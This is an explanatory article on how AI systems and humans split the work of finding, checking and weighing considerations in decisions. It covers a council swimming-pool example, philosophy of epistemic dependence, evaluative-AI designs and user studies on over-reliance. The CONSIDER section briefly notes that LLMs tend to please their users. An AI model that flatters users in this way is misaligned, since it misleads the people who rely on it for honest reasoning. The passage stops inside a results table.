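# The division of epistemic labour between AI systems and humans in decision-making

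## Reasons, options and the steps of a decision

The division of epistemic labour between AI systems and humans is the way they split the work of finding, checking and weighing the reasons that bear on a decision. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and its justification. The idea is older than AI and applies to any group whose members divide the work of inquiry, such as a hospital team or a laboratory. The AI systems range from the diagnostic programs that researchers began building for physicians in the 1970s to large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Any of these systems can help with a decision without making it. A program can propose courses of action and list points for and against them, and people can then judge whether those points are true, relevant and sufficiently important.

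### A council and its swimming pool

An invented case shows the parts of such a decision. A town council owns an ageing swimming pool and must repair it, close it or lease it to a private operator. The councillors ask an AI system what they should take into account, and it lists five points:

- (a) The pool has 60,000 visits a year.
- (b) The nearest other pool is nine miles away.
- (c) A famous swimmer opened the pool.
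- (d) Closure would save the running costs.
- (e) The council has a legal duty to provide a public pool.

Points (a) and (b) are true and bear on the choice. The swimmer did open the pool, but that has no bearing on what to do with it now. Closure would save the running costs, but it would also cost money (redundancy pay, making the building safe), so (d) does not show that the council would save money overall. The legal duty in (e) does not exist. The list also omits the fact that local schools teach children to swim there.

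The decision breaks into steps, though people seldom take them in order. Somebody frames the question. "What should we do with this building?" and "How should people in this town get to swim?" are different questions, and only the second is likely to bring to mind a subsidised bus to the pool nine miles away. Somebody generates options, which are courses of action open to the decision-maker. Then people or machines find considerations, check each for truth, relevance and sufficiency, weigh what is left, and choose. Later steps reopen earlier ones. Once a councillor remembers the swimming lessons, for example, the council has a new option, a lease that reserves weekday mornings for schools. The steps can be divided much more finely, and *What physicians reason about during admission case review* uses a list of 26 reasoning tasks.

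A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action or a belief. A consideration is anything that someone puts forward as a reason, whether or not it is one. The supposed legal duty is therefore a consideration but not a reason, because no such duty exists. A reason also differs from a motive. A councillor may vote for repair because her brother wants the building contract, but this motive only explains her vote and does not count in favour of it.

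A consideration is relevant if it would bear on which option to choose, supposing it were true. The claim about the legal duty is therefore relevant even though it is false, because a real duty would weigh heavily against closure. The claim about the famous swimmer is true, but it does not bear on the choice. Relevance also depends on other facts. For example, the opening would be relevant if it had earned the building a protected status that forbids demolition.

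An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and together sufficient to support its conclusion. This is a standard test in informal logic, the study of arguments as people make them in ordinary language. Because relevance is part of cogency, anyone who judges whether an argument is cogent must also judge whether its premises are relevant. But people can judge relevance without judging cogency. For example, a councillor can see at once that running costs matter and still need the accounts to tell whether they matter enough. Sufficiency depends on the premises taken together. Neither the visits nor the nine miles alone is enough to justify repair, but the two combined with the school lessons might be.

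### Dependence on experts and the spread of effort

Most of what anyone believes rests on inquiries that other people made. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described the structure of this reliance as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that *p*. For example, B could be a patient, A a cardiologist and *p* the diagnosis. B has not made the inquiry and may lack the training to make it, to assess A's evidence or even to understand that evidence. Hardwig argued that B's belief is still rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

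Hardwig found the same structure in science. One physics article of the time had 99 authors, who had measured about 300,000 events to isolate 47, and many of them would not have known how a given number in the article was obtained. He concluded that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community rather than any single member knows it.

On this account, B's reasons are evidence about A, not about *p*. Learning that A has evidence for the diagnosis does not strengthen the case for it, and a chain of such appeals must end with someone who holds the evidence itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, rejects the claim that people who believe on testimony have no evidence for what they believe. Hardwig had allowed for this disagreement, and thought most of his argument would hold even if B's reasons merely depend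 on A's. The requirement about where the chain ends is harder to apply when the last link is an LLM, because it is unclear whether anyone at that end understands the reasons. Understanding a reason here means grasping why a consideration supports a conclusion, so that one can apply, defend and withdraw it as circumstances change.

Deference is believing or doing something largely because a source says so. Own evaluation is accepting or rejecting a consideration after judging it by one's own knowledge and reasoning. Hardwig thought that a rational layman usually defers on matters where experts exist. The layman may raise objections, even a devastating one, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is "cogent and germane", so the layman leaves that judgement to the expert. The main exception is evidence that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.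 Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument directly.

An arrangement in which a machine proposes considerations and people judge them has the same form, with the machine in the layman's role. Hardwig's argument supports it only where the people are the better judges. If a system came to judge relevance and sufficiency better than the councillors do, it would seem to follow that the system should have the final say. But Hardwig based the expert's authority on commitment to inquiry as well as competence at it, and it is far from obvious that a machine has commitments. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, also argues that scientists who cannot check each other's work depend on trust between agents who can answer for what they did, and that because an AI application is not such an agent, scientists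 can rely on it but cannot trust it.

Neither the AI system nor the humans need to be the better judge throughout a decision. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) criticises a way of talking about experts that moves from particular comparisons, where one person has better evidence and another reasons better about the subject, to a single ranking by general ability. For example, an AI system may well be able to draw on more statute law than any councillor, while the councillors know their town better.

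Deference has a further drawback for public bodies. In *Authority*, Willard (1990) argued that public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on expert testimony, and that deferring to it is presumptively rational but closes off debate. He did not think the solution was for everyone to master every field.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should spread its effort. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess with toy models, and all agree that a single chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography. Being rational, they all choose it and never find the structure, because only guessing with models would have worked.

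In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* workers is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's ultimate promise and *k* measures how fast it responds to extra hands. With *N* chemists available, and assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed, the group does best when the number on method I is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is smaller than *kN*, the best number of chemists for method I is less than *N*, so some chemists should work on the method that all of them consider worse. Suppose there are ten chemists, *k* is 0.2, and the promises of methods I and II are 0.5 and 0.3. If all ten use method I, they have a 43 per cent chance of success. If six use method I and four use method II, they have a 51 per cent chance. Kitcher also showed that chemists who only want to win a prize may divide themselves between the methods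 in roughly the right way when high-minded chemists would not. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of later models, attributes many of the benefits of dividing the work to differences among the agents.

Several hundred councils consulting the same system resemble Kitcher's case much more closely than a single council does. Each council may be right to use the best list available, but if they all use it, they will all miss whatever it omits.

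### Deciding, recommending and supplying considerations

How far a machine enters into a decision depends on what it hands back.

| Step | The system decides | The system recommends | The system supplies considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | People, in advance | People | People |
| Generating options | People, in advance | Mostly the system | People, the system or both |
| Finding considerations | The system | The system | The system, with additions from people |
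| Checking them | The system | The system; people may check again | People |
| Weighing them | The system | The system; people may disagree | People |
| Choosing | The system | People | People |

People accept that a pool pump can measure the chlorine and decide how to adjust the dose every few minutes. *Between competence and warmth* describes similar autonomous systems in medicine, which make limited, pre-defined types of decision, for example repeated ones that have no emotional side and that patients often already make on their own. Humans exercise their judgment beforehand, when they set the system's goals and limits.

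In recommendation-driven support, the system names an answer ("repair the pool") and may explain it. *What does it mean to provide decision support* (Richard, Mayag and colleagues, 2020) traces the history of this model in medical diagnosis. Systems of the 1980s such as INTERNIST-1 typically questioned the physician about symptoms and returned suggested diagnoses. By the end of that decade, critics were calling this the "Greek Oracle" model and turning away from it. It partly returned after a 2000 report by the US Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable medical errors caused between 44,000 and 98,000 deaths a year, which prompted a search for ways to prevent them. Physicians have mostly been slow to accept such systems in everyday consultations, and Richard and colleagues think the model itself is partly to blame because it poorly suits a user who is both competent and responsible.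 An interview study with physicians takes its title from one complaint, "Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road". A bare recommendation also compresses several steps into one output, so the user sees the same words whether "repair the pool" rests on the imaginary legal duty or on the 60,000 visits.

For ordinary consultations, Richard and colleagues instead propose an "adjustive" approach, in which the system gives physicians the patient data they need when they need it and leaves the diagnosis to them. Evaluative AI is a related design, in which the system gives evidence for and against options that the person chooses to examine. One argument for such designs is based on human limits. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that working memory restricts how many hypotheses a clinician can keep open and compare. Under load, people also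 tend to settle on an answer too early and overlook evidence against their first idea. A list of considerations can prompt them to reconsider.

Such a list isn't neutral, though, because choosing what to put on it requires judging what is relevant, and people see only the results. Pierotti and Cremaschi (2026), in *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning*, say that AI systems in psychological assessment inevitably embody theories about what counts as relevant evidence. In the council's case, the system has in effect treated the swimmer as relevant and the schools as irrelevant.

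### Which tasks suit software and which stay with doctors

*From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems* (van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef, 2021) examines which of medical professionals' epistemic tasks software could support. It argues that a clinician combines many kinds of information into a coherent "picture of the patient" and is responsible for the conclusions drawn from it. On this view, software can help with statistical reasoning and with finding patterns in complex data, but the clinician must still interpret the information, integrate it and put it into context. The system should also indicate which factors led to its advice, so that the clinician can evaluate whether they are medically plausible and whether they apply to this patient. These two checks resemble the tests for truth and relevance.

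Two arguments support this allocation. *How Artificial Intelligence can support the practice of doctors*, an article by the same researchers for the Dutch Rathenau Institute, observes that software outperforms clinicians at some well-defined tasks but cannot take in the patient's personal circumstances. It adds that software cannot bear responsibility as a doctor does. The first argument depends on the limits of present systems, so better ones could overturn it, but the second would hold however good the software became.

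Pierotti and Cremaschi divide psychological assessment into four tasks: the interview, the scoring of tests, diagnosis by category, and case formulation, which explains how this particular person's symptoms arose and persist. Software can score tests and summarise the results, and the clinician interprets them. In case formulation, the software may generate alternative hypotheses, which the clinician treats as provisional, tests and revises. They keep the clinician in charge because good hypotheses may depend on the personal encounter with the patient. Unusually for this literature, they accept that their position would be weakened by controlled studies in which AI systems, without that encounter, produced and revised formulations of comparable quality across diverse cases. They also concede that clinical supervisors contribute to formulations of patients they have never met, which is awkward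 for their argument.

Clinicians' own preferences do not match these schemes. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of decisions about sepsis, clinicians expected AI information to help little where guidelines already determine the treatment, as with early antibiotics. They saw more room for help with choices that vary from doctor to doctor, such as how much fluid to give. Dividing work by task also assumes that the tasks can be separated. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that documentation, diagnostic reasoning and contact with the patient are often inseparable in practice, and that for a trainee, writing the notes is part of thinking about the case.

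The most general proposal of this kind is the "knowledge-building partner" described by Woodruff and Hewitt (2026) in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*, an AI system that supports inquiry without claiming epistemic authority. They use the psychologist Keith Stanovich's three-part model of the mind, which separates fast automatic processes, deliberate computation, and a reflective level that governs goals and standards. They argue that LLMs are strong on the first two, for instance in recognising patterns and developing hypotheses, while reflective control remains distinctly human. They also argue that LLM outputs fall short of knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. The proposal includes design requirements for prompts, systems and models. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and its weak point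 is the claim that reflective control is distinctly human. If a future model regulated its own reasoning well, the case for the human share of the work would have to rest on commitment and responsibility alone.

### Checking, and leaving the checking to the system

The council members might ask whether they are able to check their five points. They might also ask whether they can skip the checking and leave it to the system. These questions are easy to confuse, and they can have different answers.

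Anyone with a map can check the nine miles, but nobody needs to if the system almost never gets distances wrong. The council's solicitor can check the legal duty in an afternoon, and someone should ask her to if the system sometimes invents duties. Hardwig could not check the evidence for relativity because even freshman calculus was too hard for him, but he thought it rational to believe the physicists anyway. If a new system with no track record forecasts from sensor readings that the pool's roof will last eleven years, the councillors can neither check the forecast nor safely trust it.

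Evidence on one question therefore does not carry over to the other. An experiment in which people spot bad reasons shows that they can spot them, but not how often the system produces bad reasons when nobody is checking. A system with a high accuracy score may still make rare errors that no user could detect. The two questions are connected, though, because grounds for leaving the checking to a system usually come from someone having checked it before. Hardwig saw how weak a layman's own grounds can be. By asking the right questions, the layman might expose the more obvious quacks, but beyond that he has to ask other experts, which only extends his dependence.

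The swimming lessons raise a difficulty for both. The councillors can check every point, strike out the swimmer and the legal duty, add the cost of closing to the sum in (d), and still shut the pool without considering the schools, because they can only check what is on the list. Leaving the job to the system helps only if its lists are complete as well as accurate, and getting five points right is no evidence that it hasn't missed a sixth. Somebody has to look beyond the list to find a missing point, for instance by asking the people who use the pool on a weekday morning.

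## Systems that supply considerations instead of recommendations

The council received its five points as a finished list. With evaluative AI, the councillors would instead have picked an option themselves, such as the lease, and asked for the evidence on it. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) proposed this design as an alternative to recommendation-driven support.

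### Miller's case against recommendations

Miller compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, yet most decision-support software works like Bluster.

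People who receive recommendations can over-rely on them by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on them by rejecting right advice. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable, hoped that explanations would help people tell good advice from bad. Miller cites several experiments in which explanations changed decisions very little, apparently because many participants did not engage with them. In other studies, people became overconfident after reading explanations, even ones with no useful content. He also cites a few studies with better results, and notes that the discouraging ones mostly tested members of the public on tasks where mistakes had minor consequences. Clinicians treating patients may read explanations more carefully.

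An explanation also supports only the option the system prefers. A contrastive explanation, for instance, answers "Why A and not B?" with reasons for A and against B. A councillor who leans towards the lease would learn why the system rejected it but nothing in its favour. Some designers make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, a technique called cognitive forcing. Miller thinks this helps a little, but that the system is still recommending an answer, only later.

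Miller's alternative is shaped mainly by an argument from psychology. When something puzzles people, they think of possible explanations, look for evidence that bears on each, settle on one for the time being and reconsider if new evidence turns up. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning, and a doctor uses it to work out which disease is causing a patient's symptoms. If a machine gives her a diagnosis, she also has to work out why the machine produced it. Explanations of the model help her with that, but not with working out what is wrong with the patient.

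Miller also relies on a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003). Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller takes this as support for letting people start from their own hunch. But the finding also fits a system that names a first answer and then lists the evidence against it, so it doesn't rule out recommendations.

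### From a hypothesis to the evidence

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that starts with seven possible diagnoses, which he calls hypotheses. The system first filters out the unlikely ones and leaves three, without indicating which is most likely. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The system then lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then turn to another diagnosis or ask how any two compare. She controls the order of inquiry and makes the decision by combining the evidence with her own knowledge.

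In this design, either the person or the system can propose hypotheses. Miller suggests several arrangements, including one in which the system gives no input until the person has chosen an answer, and then intervenes only if its own assessment strongly conflicts with that answer. The filter in his main example gives the machine more influence than it may seem to have, because the doctor doesn't see diagnoses that fall below the cut-off and, if they trust the filter, may never ask about them.

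*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working tool of this kind that leaves all seven diagnoses open. The user uploads an image and selects a diagnosis, and the tool marks features of the image with a number for how strongly each counts for or against it. One version uses features with medical names, such as "irregular streaks". The other finds its own features, which are identified only by a number and some example images. In tests on 140 images with one of the underlying networks, the two versions scored 79.5 and 80.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 80.3 for the network alone, so showing evidence need not make the model worse. No doctors took part, and the unnamed features seem likely to be a problem for them, because it is much harder for a dermatologist to ask whether "Feature 3" bears on melanoma than whether irregular streaks do.

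Miller restricts his proposal to fairly important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. By his own account, it meets five of six criteria for good decision support: it helps people identify options, foresee outcomes, judge how likely those outcomes are, make trade-offs and understand the tool. Neither his proposal nor the recommendation-driven designs he scores meet the sixth, which is to help work out how much the people affected would care about each outcome.

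### The weight of evidence

A doctor who sees four points for a diagnosis and three against it also needs to know how strong each one is. A common measure is the weight of evidence, which builds on work by the statistician I. J. Good:

woe(*h* : *e*) = log [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not-*h*) ]

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *e* is the evidence, and P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of finding that evidence if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

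Suppose that 60 per cent of basal cell carcinomas bleed and that 20 per cent of other lesions do. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the weight is its logarithm, about 1.1. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. If the odds of carcinoma were 1:4 (a probability of 0.2) before anyone asked about bleeding, learning that the lesion bleeds raises them to 3:4 (a probability of about 0.43). The lesion is still more likely to be something else, although bleeding is good evidence of carcinoma.

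Because the weights are logarithms, the weights of separate pieces of evidence can be added. A second sign with a ratio of 3 would bring the odds to 9:4, a probability of about 0.69. Adding them is valid only if the two signs are independent, both among carcinomas and among other lesions. If lesions that bleed nearly always scar as well, adding both weights counts much of the evidence twice. The weight also depends on the list of rivals, since "not-*h*" means all the other hypotheses under consideration. If the true diagnosis is missing from the list, the tool compares the carcinoma with the wrong alternatives.

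The number doesn't account for how good or bad the outcomes would be, so evidence can strongly affect what is probably true without affecting what to do. Suppose the doctor thinks that missing a carcinoma is twenty times as bad as taking an unnecessary biopsy. She should then take a biopsy whenever the probability of carcinoma is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The probability was already 20 per cent before she considered the bleeding, so although the bleeding tripled the odds, it has no bearing on whether she should take one.

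The council's problem is worse, because "we should keep the pool" is not a hypothesis with a measurable likelihood. A tool could calculate how strongly last year's figures support a forecast of 60,000 visits next year, but it could not calculate how much a child's swimming lesson matters compared with a lower tax bill.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, make some room for human judgement by multiplying each feature's weight by an importance value that an expert sets. In their example, the model may give a high weight to dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion, and a clinician who knows that the hair is irrelevant can set its importance to zero. The clinician still has to judge relevance herself, because the multiplier only records her judgement.

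### Evidence for every answer, tested on house prices

Le and colleagues also compared evaluative AI with two alternatives in a controlled experiment. They recruited 302 members of the public, showed each of them 12 houses from a dataset for Ames, Iowa, and asked how likely each house was to have a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. By design, the model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

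| | Prediction and its evidence | The same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures how far people's confidence was from the truth, and lower is better. Over-reliance is how often people gave the model's answer when it was wrong, and under-reliance is how often they gave a different answer when it was right. The third group's Brier score was significantly better than either other group's, and the differences in time were not significant.

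People who saw the model's prediction agreed with it 82 per cent of the time when it was right and 74 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of only 8 points, so they mostly agreed either way. When the prediction was hidden and people saw evidence for only one price, the gap was about 5 points. When they saw evidence for all three prices, it was 22 points, so they were noticeably better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

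The result is partly due to the model's poor accuracy, though. If people over-relied and under-relied on a better model at the same rates as they did on this one, recommendations would produce fewer errors of both kinds combined once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. That assumption is rough, since people might trust a better model more. But many systems in use exceed that threshold, and this experiment gives no clear reason to hide their recommendations.

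A further 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for all three prices cited it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had almost equal support. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and every participant chose medium, but the true price was high. Hiding the recommendation did not prevent this error, because the evidence came from the same mistaken model. Le and colleagues tested lay people on one dataset, and they caution that experts may behave differently.

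### Arguing with the system

A display of evidence cannot respond to a person who thinks a point is irrelevant. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can. The task was to predict whether a US university would admit an applicant to graduate study. Users first say how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The system then shows its own figures, points out the largest disagreements and invites the user to discuss them. Both can revise their figures during the discussion. A statistical model supplies the system's figures, and a separate LLM conducts the conversation.

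The system revises its figure by taking a weighted average. If *A* is its current figure, *H* the user's figure, *U* the model's uncertainty and *S* the strength of the user's argument (both from 0 to 1), the new figure is

[(1 − *U*)*A* + *SH*] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

Suppose the system estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, while the user thinks they subtract 5. With an uncertainty of 0.2 and an argument strength of 0.6, the system revises its estimate to about +5.

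The LLM determines the strength of the argument by scoring what the user has written on nine criteria, including relevance, evidence and logic. This reverses the roles, because the machine assesses how strong the human's reasons are. Averaging is also an odd way to respond to a reason. The model added 11 points for applicants from the United States. If the model has no uncertainty, the formula keeps 5.5 of those points even when a user proves beyond doubt that nationality should count for nothing.

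Ma and colleagues compared this deliberative system with no help and with a conventional system, which showed a prediction and an explanation after users had made their own prediction. The 153 participants had all attended graduate school or been admitted to it. Each judged four applicants, whom the researchers had chosen as hard cases on which the model was right only about half the time. Users of the deliberative system were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for users of the conventional one. They followed wrong advice 47 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent, and were not significantly more likely to reject good advice. Fifteen of the 48 people who used the deliberative system also noticed that the model favoured American applicants over Asian ones.

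This is encouraging, but the improvement over people working alone was not statistically significant, and decisions took much longer. The median was 236 seconds with the deliberative system, 33 with the conventional one and 23 with no help. When advice is no better than chance, anything that makes people ignore it will also appear to improve decisions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold where the AI is accurate.

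The experiment also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is old by the standards of LLMs. Of the 48 users, 15 complained that the system relied too heavily on data over logic, and ten said it failed to take in human reasoning. Current models are far better at following an argument, so those complaints may be out of date. But better models may also be more persuasive when they are wrong, and this experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

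### Pilots and clinicians

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator, where they had to choose an alternative airport after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information. For a quarter of them, the system also recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. For another quarter, it highlighted possible problems at each airport, starting during normal flight, but made no recommendations. The third group had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency, and the fourth had only the table.

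When Hamburg airport closed, the system's top recommendation was Hanover, which was filling up with other diverted flights. The system had no information about traffic. Six of the eight pilots who had recommendations alone chose Hanover without thinking of traffic, compared with four of the eight who had highlights alone, three of the eight who had both, and one of the eight who had only the table. Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group with the plain table, and with eight pilots in each group, the results for the other two could easily have been different.

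The highlights also introduced a bias. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, wrongly signalling that the wetness mattered. One of these runways was at Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots who had only the table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or ignored them, but many who saw the red highlights found them hard to disregard, even though they considered the runways safe.

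Recommendations did not save time compared with highlights. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than pilots with the plain table. In the medical emergency, pilots with both highlights and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already worked out where they would go if something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots who saw a recommendation without that preparation had to start checking it.

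*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study from medicine, suggests something similar. It followed the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Over 18 months, the developers tried and failed to produce explanations of the model that satisfied clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction eventually worked. Three clinicians could compare it with their own assessments of nine infants, and they came to trust predictions they could check in this way, without needing to know how the model worked.

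Sporsem and colleagues interpret this through Miller's framework, but the system does give an answer. The clinicians saw it only after they had decided on treatment, so it served as a second opinion. The study also measured trust, not accuracy. One in ten infants in such screening has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would contain about one case, far too few to tell whether the clinicians' trust was justified.

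### Whether people want this kind of help

People may prefer to be given an answer. Miller concedes that his design takes more mental effort, and he expects many users to choose less work even though the results are worse. He cites experiments on cognitive forcing by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people least liked the versions that most reduced their over-reliance on the AI. The audience that preferred Prudence was only imagining a difficult decision.

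In these studies, the effort required depended on what the system made people do. Reading evidence for three house prices took no longer than reading a recommendation with its explanation. Highlights did not slow the pilots down either, and all of them accepted highlights, whereas 17 liked or wanted recommendations and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. By contrast, people who discussed decisions with the deliberative system spent about ten times as long on each one as people working alone, and were less satisfied. They also trusted the system less than users of the conventional system trusted theirs, which was probably sensible because the model was wrong half the time. Despite the extra time, they did not report significantly more mental effort, and 43 of the 48 said that the discussion helped them make better-informed decisions.

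So the objection is strong against systems that require a conversation about every point, and much weaker against those that lay out evidence for people to read. It still has some force against the second kind, because the researchers paid everyone in these studies to take part, and the people pricing houses could earn a bonus for getting nine of the 12 right. A busy doctor who finds a display of evidence tiresome can close it, or look for a tool that just gives the answer. The pilots' experience suggests a compromise, though only tentatively, because there were so few of them. People could explore the evidence while they have time and get a recommendation when they don't.

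### Disagreement about values

All these tasks involved predicting a fact or solving a practical problem with widely shared aims. On questions such as abortion or immigration, people often disagree about the aims, and evidence cannot settle that disagreement. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a prototype that gives users reasoned opposition to their views on such questions. They call these disputes radical because people's identities are tied to them and there is often no principled middle ground.

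The design follows John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* for taking opposing views seriously. The other side may be right, or it may be wrong but still hold part of the truth. Even if it is entirely wrong, answering it helps people understand why they believe what they do. None of these benefits requires anyone to change their mind. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues therefore reject the common practice of measuring success by how far people move towards the middle of a scale. Someone who shifts from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered the issue, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine.

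CONSIDER works in five stages. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. An LLM then asks what the user believes, why and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct. A second LLM uses the summary to write an opposing position, with core values, commitments and a main reason for rejecting the user's view. A third argues from that position and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values should take priority. Finally, other LLMs analyse the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed and differed.

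The opposing position is fixed in advance because LLMs tend to please their users, and an opponent invented during the conversation might drift towards the user's framing or become a crude reversal of it. The fixed position may still be a poor one, since the LLMs may draw on a narrow range of moral views. CONSIDER also cannot look anything up, so it can't check factual claims from either side. In the last stage, a machine also assesses the user's "epistemic humility", which goes well beyond supplying considerations.

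Hohnen-Ford and colleagues report no test of CONSIDER's effects on users. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and identified several risks in discussion. Users may defend their views more stubbornly when they feel attacked, or treat the exchange as a contest to win. With repeated use, they may adopt the system's wording of their values as their own, a moral counterpart to the loss of skill that worries doctors. They may also come to prefer arguing with a machine because it is easier than arguing with a neighbour, whereas the opposite complaint about this kind of support is that it is too much work.

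Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for controlled experiments on whether users come to understand their own and opposing positions better, and for longer studies of whether they become more willing to discuss such questions with other people. The experiments would also need to assess the quality of the opponent's arguments, since a user who cannot tell a good moral reason from a bad one could end up understanding a poor argument more clearly without seeing that it is poor. Experiments on moral advice have begun to test whether people can tell the difference.

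## How well AI systems find the considerations that matter

An AI system that lists considerations without recommending an answer still controls much of what people read before they decide, so it matters how well it selects them. Two measures from research on search engines distinguish the ways it can fail. Precision is the share of listed considerations that are relevant, and it falls when the system includes points that don't matter. Recall is the share of relevant considerations that are listed, and it falls when the system omits points that matter.

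### Precision and recall of the swimming-pool list

Four of the council's five points are relevant: the visits, the distance to the next pool, the running costs and the claim about a legal duty, which is false but still relevant. The list's precision is therefore 80 per cent. If the council gives credit only for points that are relevant and true, precision drops to 60 per cent.

Recall has to count only true points, because countless false claims would matter if they were true (a £10 million bequest, for example). The list has three true and relevant points, and it omits the school lessons and the cost of closing the building. If those five were everything that mattered, recall would be 60 per cent. But if a survey then found asbestos in the roof, a swimming club offered to share the costs, and the council learned that it couldn't sell the site, recall would fall to three out of eight, or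 38 per cent, although the list hadn't changed.

The councillors can work out precision by going through the system's list. To work out recall, they would need a complete account of what matters, which is what they wanted from the system. Researchers use a list written by experts instead, so their results are only as good as that list. Both measures also treat every point as equally important, and both change if somebody splits "60,000 visits" into visits by children, pensioners and clubs.

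A system that lists a hundred considerations can achieve high recall with low precision. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared GPT-4 with people looking for useful analogies to a business problem. GPT-4 had high recall but proposed many poor analogies, while people found fewer but chose them more precisely. The paper proposes having the LLM generate candidates and people filter them.

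### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Most tests of moral reasoning make it easy to find the considerations that matter, because the writer of the test story has already picked them out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a typical story contains only relevant details, uses words such as "steal" or "lie" that signal what is at stake, and ends with a stark question.

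One study divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why each one matters, combining these reasons into an overall judgement, and noticing what further information would help. Six LLMs (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) and members of the public did these tasks for a set of stories, and could name up to five features per story. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other lay people then compared pairs of answers and judged which was better on each task.

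The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. For the second, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new ones in neutral language, with irrelevant details mixed in, and professional philosophers responded to them too. In one story, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects a home. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train and the volunteer's build, along with three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him, but it never uses the word "neglect". He decides not to place the cat there, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else.

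The table gives the number of LLMs, out of six, whose answers raters judged significantly better or worse than those of lay people.

| Task | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighting them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching an overall judgement | 1 better | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

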